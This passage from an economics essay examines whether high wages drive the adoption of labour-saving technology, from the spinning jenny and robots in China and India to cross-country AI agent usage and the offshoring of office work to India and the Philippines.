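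With the lower pay in Allen's 2007 formula, the English return on the jenny depends heavily on how much spinners worked. If 3½ pence was the pay for a full day, the return falls to about 12 percent at 100 days a year, below what other investments paid. At 250 full days it is about 59 percent, because the jenny would have been used far more often. Low daily pay alone therefore doesn't show that the jenny was unprofitable in England.

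Humphries and Schneider's evidence seriously weakens Allen's claim that rising wages explain why the spinning jenny appeared when it did. The comparison with France remains open because settling it would require records of what French spinners were paid, and Allen relies mostly on the travel reports of the English writer Arthur Young.

### A flood, a closed border and ageing workforces

Countries are hard to compare because they differ in many ways besides wages. Three studies instead use events or population changes that made workers scarce for reasons unrelated to machinery.

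*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) compares counties hit by the Mississippi flood of 1927 with similar nearby counties that stayed dry. The flood drove many Black farm workers from their homes, and the flooded counties lost Black residents quickly and permanently. Over the following decades, landowners in the flooded counties used more machinery and other capital than those in the dry counties. The flooded counties' landowners had tried to stop the workers from leaving, which suggests that they would rather have kept cheap labour. The flood could also have changed farming in other ways, for example by damaging land and buildings, so the comparison depends on how well the dry counties match.

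*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) examines the end of the bracero programme, which brought Mexican workers to American farms on temporary contracts until the end of 1964. The US government hoped that excluding almost half a million seasonal workers would raise wages for Americans, but farm wages then rose no faster in states that had relied heavily on braceros than in states that had used few or none.

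Clemens and colleagues favour the explanation that growers changed their methods. Californian tomato growers quickly switched to a mechanical harvester that already existed but few had bought. Growers of crops with no suitable machine, such as asparagus and strawberries, tended to produce less. High labour costs therefore sped up the adoption of existing machines but did not lead to a strawberry harvester within a few years.

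*Demographics and Automation* (2022), by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, links ageing to robot adoption. Middle-aged people do much of the manual work in factories, so a country with fewer of them has a stronger reason to install robots. Ageing alone accounts for about 35 percent of the differences between countries in robot adoption. When the ratio of workers over 55 to those aged 21 to 55 rises by 10 percentage points, a country adds about 0.9 more robots per thousand workers. To reduce the risk that something else drives both trends, Acemoglu and Restrepo predict ageing from birth rates decades earlier. The effect is stronger in industries that depend on middle-aged workers, which is hard to explain if ageing countries just like technology more.

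Together these studies support the wage theory better than the case of the spinning jenny does, at least for labour-saving machines that firms can already buy. They provide less evidence about invention, although Acemoglu and Restrepo find that countries that are ageing quickly develop more new automation technology.

### Robots in China and India

In 2023 China installed 51 percent of the world's new industrial robots and India installed 1.57 percent, according to International Federation of Robotics data in Mani (2025), *Divergent Paths of Robotics Adoption in China and India*. China had 41 percent of all robots in use, and India had about 1 percent. Both countries have large workforces and wages far below American levels, so a theory based on wages alone would predict few robots in either.

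Wages explain part of this. Factory pay in China's coastal cities rose from about $400 a month in 2015 to more than $800 in 2024, and the country's working-age population is shrinking. India's workforce is young and its wages have grown more slowly. Mani also cites research that associates a 10 percent rise in China's minimum wage with 5 to 7 percent more robots per worker.

But Chinese wages are still too low to explain so many robots. The federation's figure for China in 2023, about 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, is higher than Germany's or the United States', but it is probably too high. Mani puts China's stock at just over 1.5 million robots, which at that density implies only about 32 million factory workers, when China has roughly 100 million. With the larger workforce, the density is about 150 robots per 10,000 workers, or around half the American level. That is still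 a lot for a country with wages of $800 a month, less than a quarter of what the median American customer service representative earns.

The size and mix of industry explain more of the gap. Car factories use robots heavily everywhere, and China makes far more cars than India. Within the car industry, China had 987 robots per 10,000 workers in 2023 and India had 154, a ratio of about six to one, compared with about 39 to one for the total number of robots. The car industry also took 42 percent of India's new robot installations, while Indian electronics factories bought very few.

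Government policy also played a part. China made robots a national priority in its "Made in China 2025" plan and subsidised both the firms that make them and the firms that use them. India has encouraged manufacturing in general but has had no comparable programme for automation. But subsidies to users can't be the whole explanation, because a survey that Mani cites links them to only 15 percent of the Chinese firms that had adopted robots by 2015.

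Support for robot makers may have mattered more, because it changed the price of the machine. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's new articulated robots, which have jointed arms, rose from 19 percent in 2018 to 43 percent in 2023. Mani puts the price of a Chinese robot at $20,000 to $30,000 and a foreign one at more than $50,000. At a wage of $800 a month, a $25,000 robot costs about 31 months of one worker's pay, and a $50,000 robot costs more than 62. Zeira's condition still holds here, but k, the capital a machine requires, depends on industrial policy and on how many robots local factories buy.

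### From machines to agents

A spinner or factory owner had to pay for a machine before it saved any labour. The spinning jenny cost a spinner about six months' earnings in Britain and eighteen months' in France. An Indian shop can rent an AI agent over the internet and pay for each query, so it doesn't need to borrow the price of a machine or wait for a local industry to make cheaper ones. The shop still has to pay for set-up, but that may cost far less than a robot. If so, low wages should delay the adoption of agents less than they delayed the adoption of the jenny.

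The agent's running cost still has to be lower than the wage it saves, and the type of technology still matters. Under Acemoglu's distinction, an agent that settles refunds alone is a different type of technology from an assistant that helps a clerk settle them faster. High wages make the agent more attractive, but a country with millions of clerks could be a better market for the assistant. Developers have the strongest reason to build agents for expensive work, just as Allen argues that nobody had a reason to invent the spinning jenny where wages were as low as India's. They will probably design agents for American customers and office software first. Indian firms can rent these agents but may have to adapt them.

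Low wages did not protect Indian spinners for long. In the mid-eighteenth century Bengal spun about 85 million pounds of cotton a year, while Britain imported about 3 million pounds of raw cotton. If Allen's estimates are right, Indian producers were sensible not to buy jennies, but in the nineteenth century British mills outcompeted them with machines descended from the jenny. A Manila call centre could similarly lose its American clients to firms that use agents, even if it finds its own workers cheaper.

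Scarce labour would probably push American offices towards agents less strongly than the farm studies suggest. Mississippi landowners who lost workers could not move their cotton fields abroad, and Californian tomato growers had to harvest the crop where it grew. An American shop that can't find clerks can hire them in the Philippines, so high wages may lead to offshoring before automation, as in the earlier cost example.

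Agents also allow the person who looks after the machine to work in another country. The closest precedent is the power loom. Allen agrees with Humphries and Schneider that it let mill owners replace well-paid male weavers with lower-paid women, so the saving came partly from the machine and partly from the lower wage of the worker who tended it. That worker had to stand beside the loom, whereas someone in Manila can check an agent's refunds for a shop in Ohio. Zeira's and Acemoglu's models include only the wage in the country that uses the machine, but the Ohio shop's costs also depend on Philippine wages.

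## Does AI use follow wages across countries?

People in India use AI much less than people in Singapore or the United States, as expected if low wages delay automation. But the main cross-country figures come from AI companies' records of chatbot use, which don't show whether a firm chose an agent over a clerk. Rich countries also differ from poor ones in many ways besides wages.

### Richer countries use more AI

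*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compares countries' use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, based on a million conversations on the company's chat service, Claude.ai. A country's score is its share of Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population, so a country with average use per working-age person scores 1. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Per working-age person, Singapore used Claude about 17 times as much as India.

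Anthropic's brief on India, which uses November 2025 data, ranks the country second in the world for total Claude use, with 5.8 percent of conversations. Per working-age person, India ranked 101st of 116 countries, about as expected from its income.

*Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia came first in the latest release, from June 2026, with a share of Claude usage more than six times its share of population. It had scored 4.1 in the 2025 report. In the same release, Anthropic (2026) warns that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more and more sessions are long-running agent tasks. The 2025 country scores cover only Claude.ai and leave out companies that connect their own software to Claude, so they are weakest on the kind of use that could replace a worker.

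Microsoft uses a simpler measure, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026), those for the first quarter of 2026 from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the latest, for the second quarter, from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The table adds the gap and the ratio between the two groups of countries.

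| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide has widened in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio has barely changed, so use is growing at nearly the same proportional rate in both groups. Either pattern could occur if wages affected AI use. In the extension of Esposito and Zhang's model above, the gap between a high-wage and a low-wage country first grew and then disappeared as AI improved.

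### Income brings more than high wages

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft estimates AI use in each country. Microsoft starts with the share of its users who visit AI services such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, counting only people with at least 90 minutes of activity a month. It multiplies that share by an estimate of how many people in the country have a computer or tablet, then scales the result up to allow for phones. Across countries, the rank correlation between the final estimate and income per head is 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

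Part of this correlation comes from differences in computer ownership. If half of Microsoft's users in both Germany and Kenya used AI, Kenya's figure would still be much lower because fewer Kenyans own a computer. That would be a real difference in access, but it wouldn't be evidence of whether Kenyan firms prefer clerks to software. The adjustment for phones is also uncertain, since it assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they do the rest of their internet use. An error in that assumption would matter most in countries where people mainly go online by phone.

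Misra and colleagues describe a funnel in which people need electricity to have the internet, the internet to learn digital skills, and digital skills to make much use of AI. All four rise with income, and only 27 percent of people in low-income countries have reliable internet access. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak data, management and institutions as barriers to adoption.

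Low pay can also reduce AI use by making subscriptions unaffordable for workers, without affecting any firm's choice between a worker and a machine. A $20 monthly subscription would take about half a percent of the median American customer service representative's pay, but about 6 percent of the average Filipino call-centre agent's. Cheaper subscriptions would make AI more affordable for the Filipino agent, but they wouldn't change how much an employer saves by replacing the agent.

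In some countries, AI use doesn't follow wages. In Misra and colleagues' 2025 ranking, 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 25.4 percent of Jordanians and 25.1 percent of Costa Ricans, who earn far less. The United States had reached 33 percent by the second quarter of 2026 but ranked 21st, behind Singapore at 64.3 percent. Misra and colleagues suggest that public attitudes, education, regulation and how far workplaces have built AI into their work might explain why some rich countries lag.

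### Separating the mix of jobs from wages

Rich countries also have more office jobs, which are the jobs AI agents can do. A country where most people farm or lay bricks would use few agents even if its wages were as high as Switzerland's. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) estimates how much the mix of jobs affects AI use.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used two of Anthropic's language models to rate 18,796 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of what workers in each occupation do. The models placed each task at one of four levels. At the first level, an agent has no meaningful role, and at the second it assists a person step by step. At the third, an agent can do substantial parts of the task, but a person still has to do or check something. At the fourth, it can finish the whole task. Tasks at the third and fourth levels count as delegable. The researchers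 then combined the ratings into scores for 433 occupations and weighted these by how many people work in each occupation in 146 countries.

| Country group | Delegable share of work | Share an agent could do in full |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 22.5% | 1.1% |
| Lower-middle income | 28.3% | 1.8% |
| Upper-middle income | 35.0% | 2.7% |
| High income | 48.7% | 3.7% |

India's share is 27.8 percent and that of the United States is 51.9 percent. The share is about five percentage points higher for each doubling of income per head. Each occupation has the same score in every country, so wages can't affect these figures directly. A payroll clerk's work is rated equally delegable in India and the United States, and India's share is lower only because a smaller proportion of its workers are in high-scoring occupations such as payroll.

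The index therefore gives the AI use expected from a country's mix of jobs alone. Across 101 countries, the correlation between the delegable share and Claude use per working-age person is 0.86. Before seeing the results, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño predicted that middle-income countries would use AI less than their jobs would suggest, but they found no such shortfall. The difference between middle-income and high-income countries was 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely countries vary), and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 27 percent of the time (p = 0.27).

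This is evidence against a strong wage effect, since cheap labour should have left such a shortfall. But it is weaker than it looks, because the test converts both measures to standard deviations from their averages and so compares only countries' relative positions. Singapore's delegable share is 64.2 percent, about 2.3 times India's, while its score on Anthropic's 2025 index was 17 times India's. The test can't detect this mismatch. If use were proportional to delegable work, most of the gap in use between India and Singapore would need another explanation, which could be wages, internet access, skills or the price of a subscription.

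Converting to standard deviations also makes very low use look less extreme than it is. If the average country scored 1 on the use index and the standard deviation was 1.3, a country scoring 0.1 would be only 0.7 standard deviations below average, even though its people used Claude a tenth as much. Use can't fall below zero, so poor countries can't score very far below average on it, though they can on delegability. This may explain why low-income countries were 0.81 standard deviations closer to rich countries on use than on delegability. Taken at face value, that result means the poorest countries use more AI than their jobs would suggest, which is the reverse of what the wage theory predicts.

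Income alone accounts for 71 percent of the variation in delegability between countries, so anything that rises with income, including wages, will tend to correlate with delegability too. A better test would compare countries with similar jobs and internet access but different pay.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño caution that the figures on use come from one company's product and count conversations rather than delegated work. The same company's models rated the tasks, so the ratings and the figures on use might agree partly because both reflect the same assumptions about what AI is good at. They also note that the task descriptions are American, and an Indian accountant may do different things from an American one. When they used a European list of skills instead of the American tasks, the increase associated with a doubling of income fell from five percentage points to about three.

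The ratings also depend heavily on the model. One model rated 35.3 percent of the world's work as delegable, and the other 51.4 percent. Student raters led by Jiménez Londoño agreed with the models' ratings of 300 tasks 71 percent of the time, but no independent raters checked the index. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also say that a firm may never delegate a task that an agent could do in full, because the agent costs too much relative to local wages. Their index is therefore an upper limit on use, and low wages may keep actual use below it.

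In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) allowed for the same job being more open to automation in some countries than in others. They used a language model to rate O\*NET tasks separately for each of 124 countries, asking whether current technology, including robots and ordinary software as well as AI, could realistically take over a meaningful part of the task there. The share of tasks exposed in this way, whether or not they have actually been automated, ranges from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China.

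Ratings of AI exposure depend heavily on local conditions in poor countries. Across low-income countries, 43.2 percent of all ratings switch from exposed to unexposed when the question is about that country instead of the United States, compared with 6.7 percent in high-income countries. Adding the local ratings to a forecast of how many firms use AI made it more accurate in 19 of the 23 European countries that Garg and colleagues tested.

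Income per head and internet use were the best predictors of a country's exposed share, followed by schooling and the quality of government and regulation. Garg and colleagues didn't test wages as a predictor, and they make no causal claims about the other factors. Wages might also have influenced the model's ratings, because they had to account for whether automation made economic sense in each country. The model's explanations focus more on practical conditions, such as automation being easier where firms have machinery, digital records and connected systems, and harder where the work depends on local knowledge and trust. China ranks first, above countries with much higher pay. This fits the earlier evidence on robots, where industrial policy and the mix of factories mattered as well as wages.

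### Why low-use countries hand over whole tasks

Appel and colleagues found in Anthropic's data that people in India hand work over to AI entirely more often than people in higher-wage countries do. This goes against the simple wage prediction, since lower wages should give people less reason to hand work over.

The Anthropic Economic Index divides conversations with Claude into automation and augmentation. In automation, a user gives Claude a task and accepts the result with little discussion, or returns only to report errors. In augmentation, the user works on the task with Claude, asks it to explain something or has it check the user's own work. Some tasks suit one pattern more than the other, and low-use countries have an unusual mix of tasks. In India, for example, coding made up more than half of use, compared with about a third worldwide. Even after allowing for the mix of tasks, people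 in low-use countries were more likely than people in high-use countries to hand over a complete task.

The India brief shows a similar pattern, although its comparisons don't adjust for the mix of tasks. Indian users gave Claude more freedom to make decisions, averaging 3.60 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.38 worldwide. They also gave it bigger tasks, which would have taken a person 3.8 hours without AI, compared with 3.1 hours worldwide.

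One explanation is that the people who use Claude in poor countries are unusually technical. Over half of India's use comes from Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi, where the country's technology industry is concentrated. A programmer in Bangalore may be more used to delegating to software than a teacher in Melbourne, even when both make the same kind of request. As use spreads to less technical people, India's pattern of use might become more like Australia's.

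Users may also be handing over work they can't do themselves. Anthropic estimates that a person could have completed 84.6 percent of the tasks in India without AI, compared with 87.9 percent worldwide. Someone who can't write a contract in English or code in an unfamiliar language can't do much to help with the task. Whether Claude is worth using then depends on what a lawyer or specialist programmer would charge, and these specialists may be scarce and expensive even where clerks' wages are low.

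A third possibility is that rich-country users delegate whole tasks outside the chat products. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, a blog post typically took 13 rounds of discussion in its chat and desktop products, but a single prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. If programmers in rich countries moved to coding agents earlier, much of their delegation would be missing from the chat data, while their discussions would remain.

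Low wages could even explain the combination of low overall use and more complete delegation. In the earlier example, where an agent costs $7 for a one-hour task, a firm paying $40 an hour gains from the agent as long as people spend less than about 50 minutes checking its work. At $8 an hour, the limit is seven and a half minutes. Low-wage firms should therefore use agents less often, and mostly for tasks they can hand over almost completely. However, most people who use a chatbot pay nothing or a flat fee, so this reasoning about the cost of each task applies better to firms than to them.

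The records also cover only what happens in the conversation. A clerk who takes a draft from Claude and spends an hour fixing it by hand appears to have delegated the whole task, while one who asks Claude to fix it appears to have collaborated. Fixing drafts by hand costs less where wages are low, so some apparent delegation there might be unrecorded oversight work.

### Pay and AI use within a country

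If wages drive adoption, people should also use AI most for high-wage work within a country. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) tests this using skill files, which are written instructions that tell an agent how to do a particular job. The study collected about 888,000 skill files shared on GitHub and measured how closely the text of each matched the tasks in O\*NET. An occupation gets a high score if its tasks resemble many of the files. Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041.

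The scores rise with pay. Among occupations with the same educational requirements, doubling the median wage goes with a score about 0.025 higher, which is most of the gap between occupations a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking. But well-paid jobs also tend to be jobs that AI tools can do. Once Lee and colleagues allow for that, the increase falls to about 0.015, and pay still matters, but less than what the tools can do.

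The pattern reverses for occupations that usually require a master's degree or more, where better-paid jobs score lower. A wage theory would predict the most effort on those jobs, because an hour saved there is worth the most. Lee and colleagues suggest that such work may be hard to write down as instructions, or that professionals may choose not to write it down because they want to control how their work changes. They can't distinguish between these two explanations with their data.

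The study provides no evidence about whether AI use follows wages across countries. It uses American wages regardless of who wrote the files, so an Indian programmer's file raises the score for programmers at American pay. It also compares different occupations, such as programmers and roofers, while a comparison between countries would need people doing the same work for different pay. Finally, it covers only what people chose to publish, so it leaves out companies' private agents.

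Spending on computing follows a similar pattern. Anthropic's June 2026 report matches conversations about work to occupations. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third. Marketing managers earn $80 an hour and editors $37, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks. Esposito and Zhang's rule roughly predicts this pattern, since it is worth spending more on computing to save a better-paid worker's time. But about 44 percent of the relationship comes from what people ask for, such as an app instead of an explanation, so people in better-paid jobs may simply make bigger requests.

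Fan and Nguyen (2026) come closer to comparing countries in an IMF working paper, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, which ranks occupations by each country's own wages. Their index is zero if people use Claude for each occupation's work in proportion to its number of workers, and close to 1 if nearly all use is for the best-paid occupations. It is 0.49 in the United States and 0.98 in Tanzania, where professionals are fewer than 5 percent of workers.

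Fan and Nguyen find that AI use is more concentrated in poorer countries and in those whose regulations are less ready for AI, and that it spreads to other occupations faster where English is an official language. A wage theory would predict that poor countries use AI mainly for their best-paid work, because it saves enough money only there. But access could also explain the pattern, since professionals in Tanzania, for example, are also the people most likely to have a computer, a reliable connection and good English. Fan and Nguyen also note that Claude has attracted many software engineers, which probably exaggerates the concentration. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the concentration index fell in 53 of 110 countries, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months.

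### What a seller of agents sees in Southeast Asia

The most direct statement that wages affect the choice between AI agents and workers comes from Arun Kumar Parameswaran, who runs South and Southeast Asia for Salesforce, an American business software company that sells agents. In Computer Weekly's *Emerging markets prioritise top-line growth with agentic AI*, he says that an agent costs far less than a person for most uses in Singapore, but still costs more than hiring someone in the rest of Southeast Asia.

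Parameswaran says that firms in the region therefore approve agents that bring in revenue sooner than agents that cut costs. One kind of revenue agent scores old sales leads that nobody has followed up and books appointments without a person's help. This fits the break-even wage, because no one was doing the work before. The agent has to bring in more in sales than it costs to run, but it doesn't have to cost less than a clerk. A firm in Jakarta could reasonably buy that agent while leaving its refund queries to staff.

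This is one executive's account, without prices or numbers of customers. Salesforce has a reason to present the choice this way, since it would like to sell sales agents in places where its cost-cutting agents are hard to sell. But a company that sells agents has little to gain from admitting that they cost more than people, so the admission deserves some weight. The account also concerns what Salesforce's customers pay, and a firm that built its own agent from a cheaper model might reach a different answer. A survey asking firms in Indonesia, India and Brazil why they had turned down an agent, with cheap labour among the possible reasons, would be stronger evidence.

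Other evidence suggests that cost is rarely what limits use. Appel and colleagues found that businesses connecting their own software to Claude were only weakly sensitive to price, and that the tasks they ran most often tended to be the more expensive ones. The model's capabilities and the value of the task seemed to matter more. But the data cover only businesses that had already decided to pay, so they would miss a firm in Manila that worked out the cost and kept its clerks. Srini Tallapragada, Salesforce's president and chief engineering officer, told Computer Weekly that the main obstacle for customers is finding uses that create value and reorganising the business around them, which is a problem in both high-wage and low-wage countries.

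How vendors charge for agents could also affect whether they are cheaper than workers. Salesforce offers a licence that covers unlimited use of its agents for a fixed fee over two or three years. A Jakarta firm that bought one for its sales team could also use the agents to answer refund queries for no extra fee. It would still have to pay for set-up and checking, but it would no longer be comparing its clerks' wages with a charge for every query.

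## How office work moved to India and the Philippines

Office work could move to lower-wage countries only where the savings on wages exceeded the extra cost of working at a distance, which fell quickly in the 1990s.

### When a task is worth sending abroad

Trade theory traditionally dealt with countries exchanging finished goods. *Trading Tasks* (Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006; final version 2008) deals instead with trade in tasks. A firm needs many tasks to make its product and can locate each one at home or abroad. A task takes more labour at a distance if it is hard to describe in rules, hard to transmit or best delivered in person.

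The model ranks tasks from easiest to hardest to do at a distance. A task at position i that takes one hour at home takes β × t(i) hours abroad. Here t(i) is the difficulty of that particular task, and β (beta) reflects the general state of communications and transport. If w is the home wage and F the foreign wage, the firm sends abroad every task up to position I, where the two costs are equal:

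w = β × t(I) × F

Work done at a distance therefore costs the buyer a multiple of the foreign wage. In the earlier example, an American firm paid $12 for an hour of Indian work that cost an Indian firm $8, a multiple of 1.5. If American wages are five times Indian wages, the firm saves money by sending any task with a multiple below 5 to India. Skill is only a rough guide to which tasks those are, because distance adds little to the cost of some skilled work and a lot to the cost of some unskilled work.

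The model's most surprising result concerns the home workers whose tasks leave. The firm's labour bill, as a fraction of what it would pay to do everything at home, is:

Ω = 1 − I + (∫ t(i) di from 0 to I) ÷ t(I)

Suppose the multiplier rises steadily from 1 for the easiest task to 9 for the hardest. With a five-to-one wage gap, the firm sends the easier half of the tasks abroad. Their average multiplier is 3, so they cost three fifths of what they would cost at home. Ω, the cost of all the tasks relative to doing them at home, is therefore 0.8. The firm saves as much as if its home workers had become 25 percent more productive.

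If phone calls get cheaper and β falls, the firm saves mainly on the tasks it already sends abroad. The tasks that move as a result save it almost nothing, since they were only just too expensive to send before. The saving lets the firm expand and hire more people at home for the tasks that remain, which pushes up their wages. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg call this the productivity effect. In a small economy with two industries and fixed world prices, it is the only effect, and low-skilled workers gain. The same reasoning applies to programmers and accountants if their tasks move.

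Two other effects can cancel the gain. Displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, and in a large economy the price of labour-intensive goods tends to fall, taking wages down with it. Rossi-Hansberg, in *Lecture 4*, gives the condition for workers to gain in a small economy that makes a single product:

σ × γ × η > 1 − θ

σ is how easily firms substitute low-skilled for high-skilled labour, γ the offshored share of the cost of low-skilled tasks, η how steeply the cost of distance rises at the margin, and θ low-skilled labour's share of all costs. In the example above, γ is 0.375 and η is 0.8. If θ is one half, home workers gain only if σ is above about 1.7. When no work has yet moved, γ is zero and the first tasks to leave lower wages.

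There is little evidence that offshoring raises blue-collar wages at home. Rossi-Hansberg notes that American blue-collar wages stayed roughly flat over the decade to 2005, when changes in trade prices should have pushed them down, but calls it "a bit heroic" to credit offshoring with the difference. The economist John Taylor objects that the result requires an innovation that lowers the cost of every offshored task at once, as the internet did. A better scanner doesn't make it cheaper to answer phones abroad, so it produces little of the saving that the wage gain depends on.

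### Why distance became cheaper

For *Went for Cost, Stayed for Quality?* (2003), Dossani and Kenney interviewed 46 firms in India that together employed about 40 percent of the country's business process outsourcing workers. American companies had first moved back offices from expensive cities to small Midwestern towns, which probably saved them 20 to 30 percent, but the towns had too few workers for large operations.

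India had plenty of workers, and technology was making them easier to reach. The cost of transmitting data fell by more than half in a decade, and prices dropped further when the dot-com boom left a glut of fibre-optic cable. By 2003 a toll-free call cost little more to answer in India than in the United States. Scanners could process 200 pages a minute, so nobody had to ship the paper. The scans were usually images rather than text a computer could read, so they still had to be read by people, who could work from anywhere.

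Companies were also replacing their own software with standard packages such as SAP and PeopleSoft, partly because they feared that old programs would fail in the year 2000. A worker in Bangalore could learn one package and use it for many clients. During those years, Indian software firms repaired old programs for foreign customers, and their record helped foreign companies trust Indian back offices. Managers were also breaking processes such as insurance claims into separate steps to find savings. A step that needed no face-to-face contact could then move abroad without the rest.

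Moving office work abroad still added some costs. Some Indian contractors generated their own electricity, kept a second generator in reserve and used the public grid only as a last resort, because clients worried about interruptions.

State Farm, an American insurer, paid a new claims adjuster $1,500 a month in 2000, and Dossani and Kenney estimate that the same person would have earned at most $300 in India. The firms they interviewed assumed that a move had to save at least 40 percent. If labour were the only cost, this requirement would lower the model's limit on the multiplier from 5 to 3. Firms probably wanted the margin to cover the risk and initial effort of moving a process, which the model leaves out.

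The timing supports the model, since Indian wages had been low for decades before the work moved, but it can't show how much each change contributed. Profits were weak after 2000, and Dossani and Kenney found that this pressure alone led some companies to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

### Captive centres, contractors and call centres

Western companies owned the first large back offices in India, which the industry calls captive centres. American Express opened one in Gurgaon, near Delhi, in 1994, as part of a plan to consolidate 46 processing centres into three. According to Dataquest's *American Express (India)*, the Gurgaon centre served Japan and the Asia-Pacific region at first, not the United States. Raman Roy, who set it up, told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, that the company's Indian card operation had already proved better and cheaper per transaction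 than its offices in richer countries.

General Electric then hired Roy. Kennedy (2003) recounts in *IT-Enabled Services (C)* that an internal study had found up to $10 billion of overhead that GE might outsource, and that GE opened its own centre in Gurgaon in October 1996. GE's financial arm came to employ 12,000 people in India, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The success of these centres reassured other companies, many of which hired contractors instead of building their own. India's offshore back-office workforce grew from 106,000 in March 2002 to 171,500 a year later.

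In India's technology industry, back-office work now brings in less revenue than IT services. *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), from the trade association Nasscom, estimates the industry's revenue at $315 billion for the year to March 2026, including $149 billion from IT services and $59 billion from business process management, a newer name for BPO. The industry employs 5.95 million people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*, though this includes people who serve Indian customers or make software and hardware. NITI Aayog's *India's Technology Services* (2026), from a government think tank, puts the sector at nearly 7 percent of GDP and the American share of its exports at almost 60 percent.

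The Philippines specialised in phone calls. AFP's *Philippines overtakes India as call centre capital* (December 2010) quoted President Benigno Aquino as saying that the industry had been "a virtual non-entity in 2001". The Philippine central bank's *Results of the 2010 Survey of Information Technology-Business Process Outsourcing (IT-BPO) Services* cites press figures showing that Philippine call centres then employed about 350,000 people and Indian ones about 330,000. The survey credits Filipinos' conversational English and familiarity with Western culture. In the model's terms, phone calls had a lower multiplier in Manila than in Bangalore. Filipino call-centre workers now earn somewhat more than Indian ones, so if the same was true in 2010, the work went to the country with higher wages. Indian contractors also opened call centres in the Philippines.

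The table shows the industry's growth in the Philippines. The figures from 2016 onwards come from *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026), published by the industry association IBPAP.

| Year | Workers | Revenue | Revenue per worker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 536,000 | $10.1 billion | $18,800 | Department of Economic Statistics |
| 2016 | 1.15 million | $22.9 billion | $19,900 | IBPAP |
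| 2019 | 1.30 million | $26.3 billion | $20,200 | IBPAP |
| 2022 | 1.57 million | $32.5 billion | $20,700 | IBPAP |
| 2025 | 1.89 million | $40.3 billion | $21,300 | IBPAP |

Philippine GDP was about $200 billion in 2010, so the industry's revenue was equivalent to about 5 percent of it. By 2024 revenue was equivalent to 8.2 percent of GDP, according to AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, and the industry employed 3.8 percent of the country's workers. Comparing revenue with GDP overstates the industry's share of the economy, because revenue includes money that firms pass on to their suppliers, which GDP doesn't count twice. The association still expects growth in 2026, but in July it cut its 2028 projections for revenue and jobs (Desiderio, 2026, *IT-BPM industry lowers outlook*).

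Captive centres, now called global capability centres, have again become a source of growth in India. Nasscom says they take responsibility for critical functions instead of simply adding staff. In the Philippines they employ 270,000 people, about 14 percent of the industry's workforce, and bring in about 22 percent of its revenue.

### Earlier automation and a growing workforce

Offices automated a lot of simple work before AI agents arrived. Phone menus let callers check a balance by pressing keys, websites let them change an address, and robotic process automation, software that follows fixed rules, copied data between systems. Contractors used these tools too. The Philippine central bank's 2010 survey lists automated phone menus among the methods that define a contact centre, and the country's contact centres increased their staff by 28.9 percent that year.

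*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) follows 13 listed Indian IT companies from 2010 to 2025 and finds that the spread of cloud computing and deep learning in 2015 and 2016 did not slow hiring at the companies whose work was most exposed to AI. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, and the companies mostly write software rather than answer phones.

The growth of call centres in India and the Philippines is weak evidence that automation creates as much work as it removes. The usual explanation for this growth is rising demand. Dossani and Kenney cite estimates that call centres employed up to 3 percent of American workers in the early 2000s, and a forecast that this would reach 5 percent by 2010. But call centres in India and the Philippines could also have grown by taking work from rich countries, even if phone menus and websites were reducing the total. For example,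 the Philippines' share of the industry's worldwide headcount rose from 15 to 17 percent between 2022 and 2025.

Much work that seemed routine was also too difficult for the software. American health insurers received about nine billion claims a year in the early 2000s, and only 46 percent arrived electronically. Insurers rejected about 30 percent of the paper claims, and a person had to find out what was wrong with each one.

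There is little sign in the Philippine figures that people moved to harder, higher-priced work as software took over the easy queries. Revenue per worker in dollars rose only 7 percent between 2016 and 2025, while American prices rose by about a third. It rose faster in pesos because the peso lost value, so contractors may have done more valuable work without charging much more in dollars. The mix of work also barely changed. In 2010, contact centres and other back-office services employed about 88 percent of the industry's workers, and the closest category in the association's 2025 figures has 89 percent.

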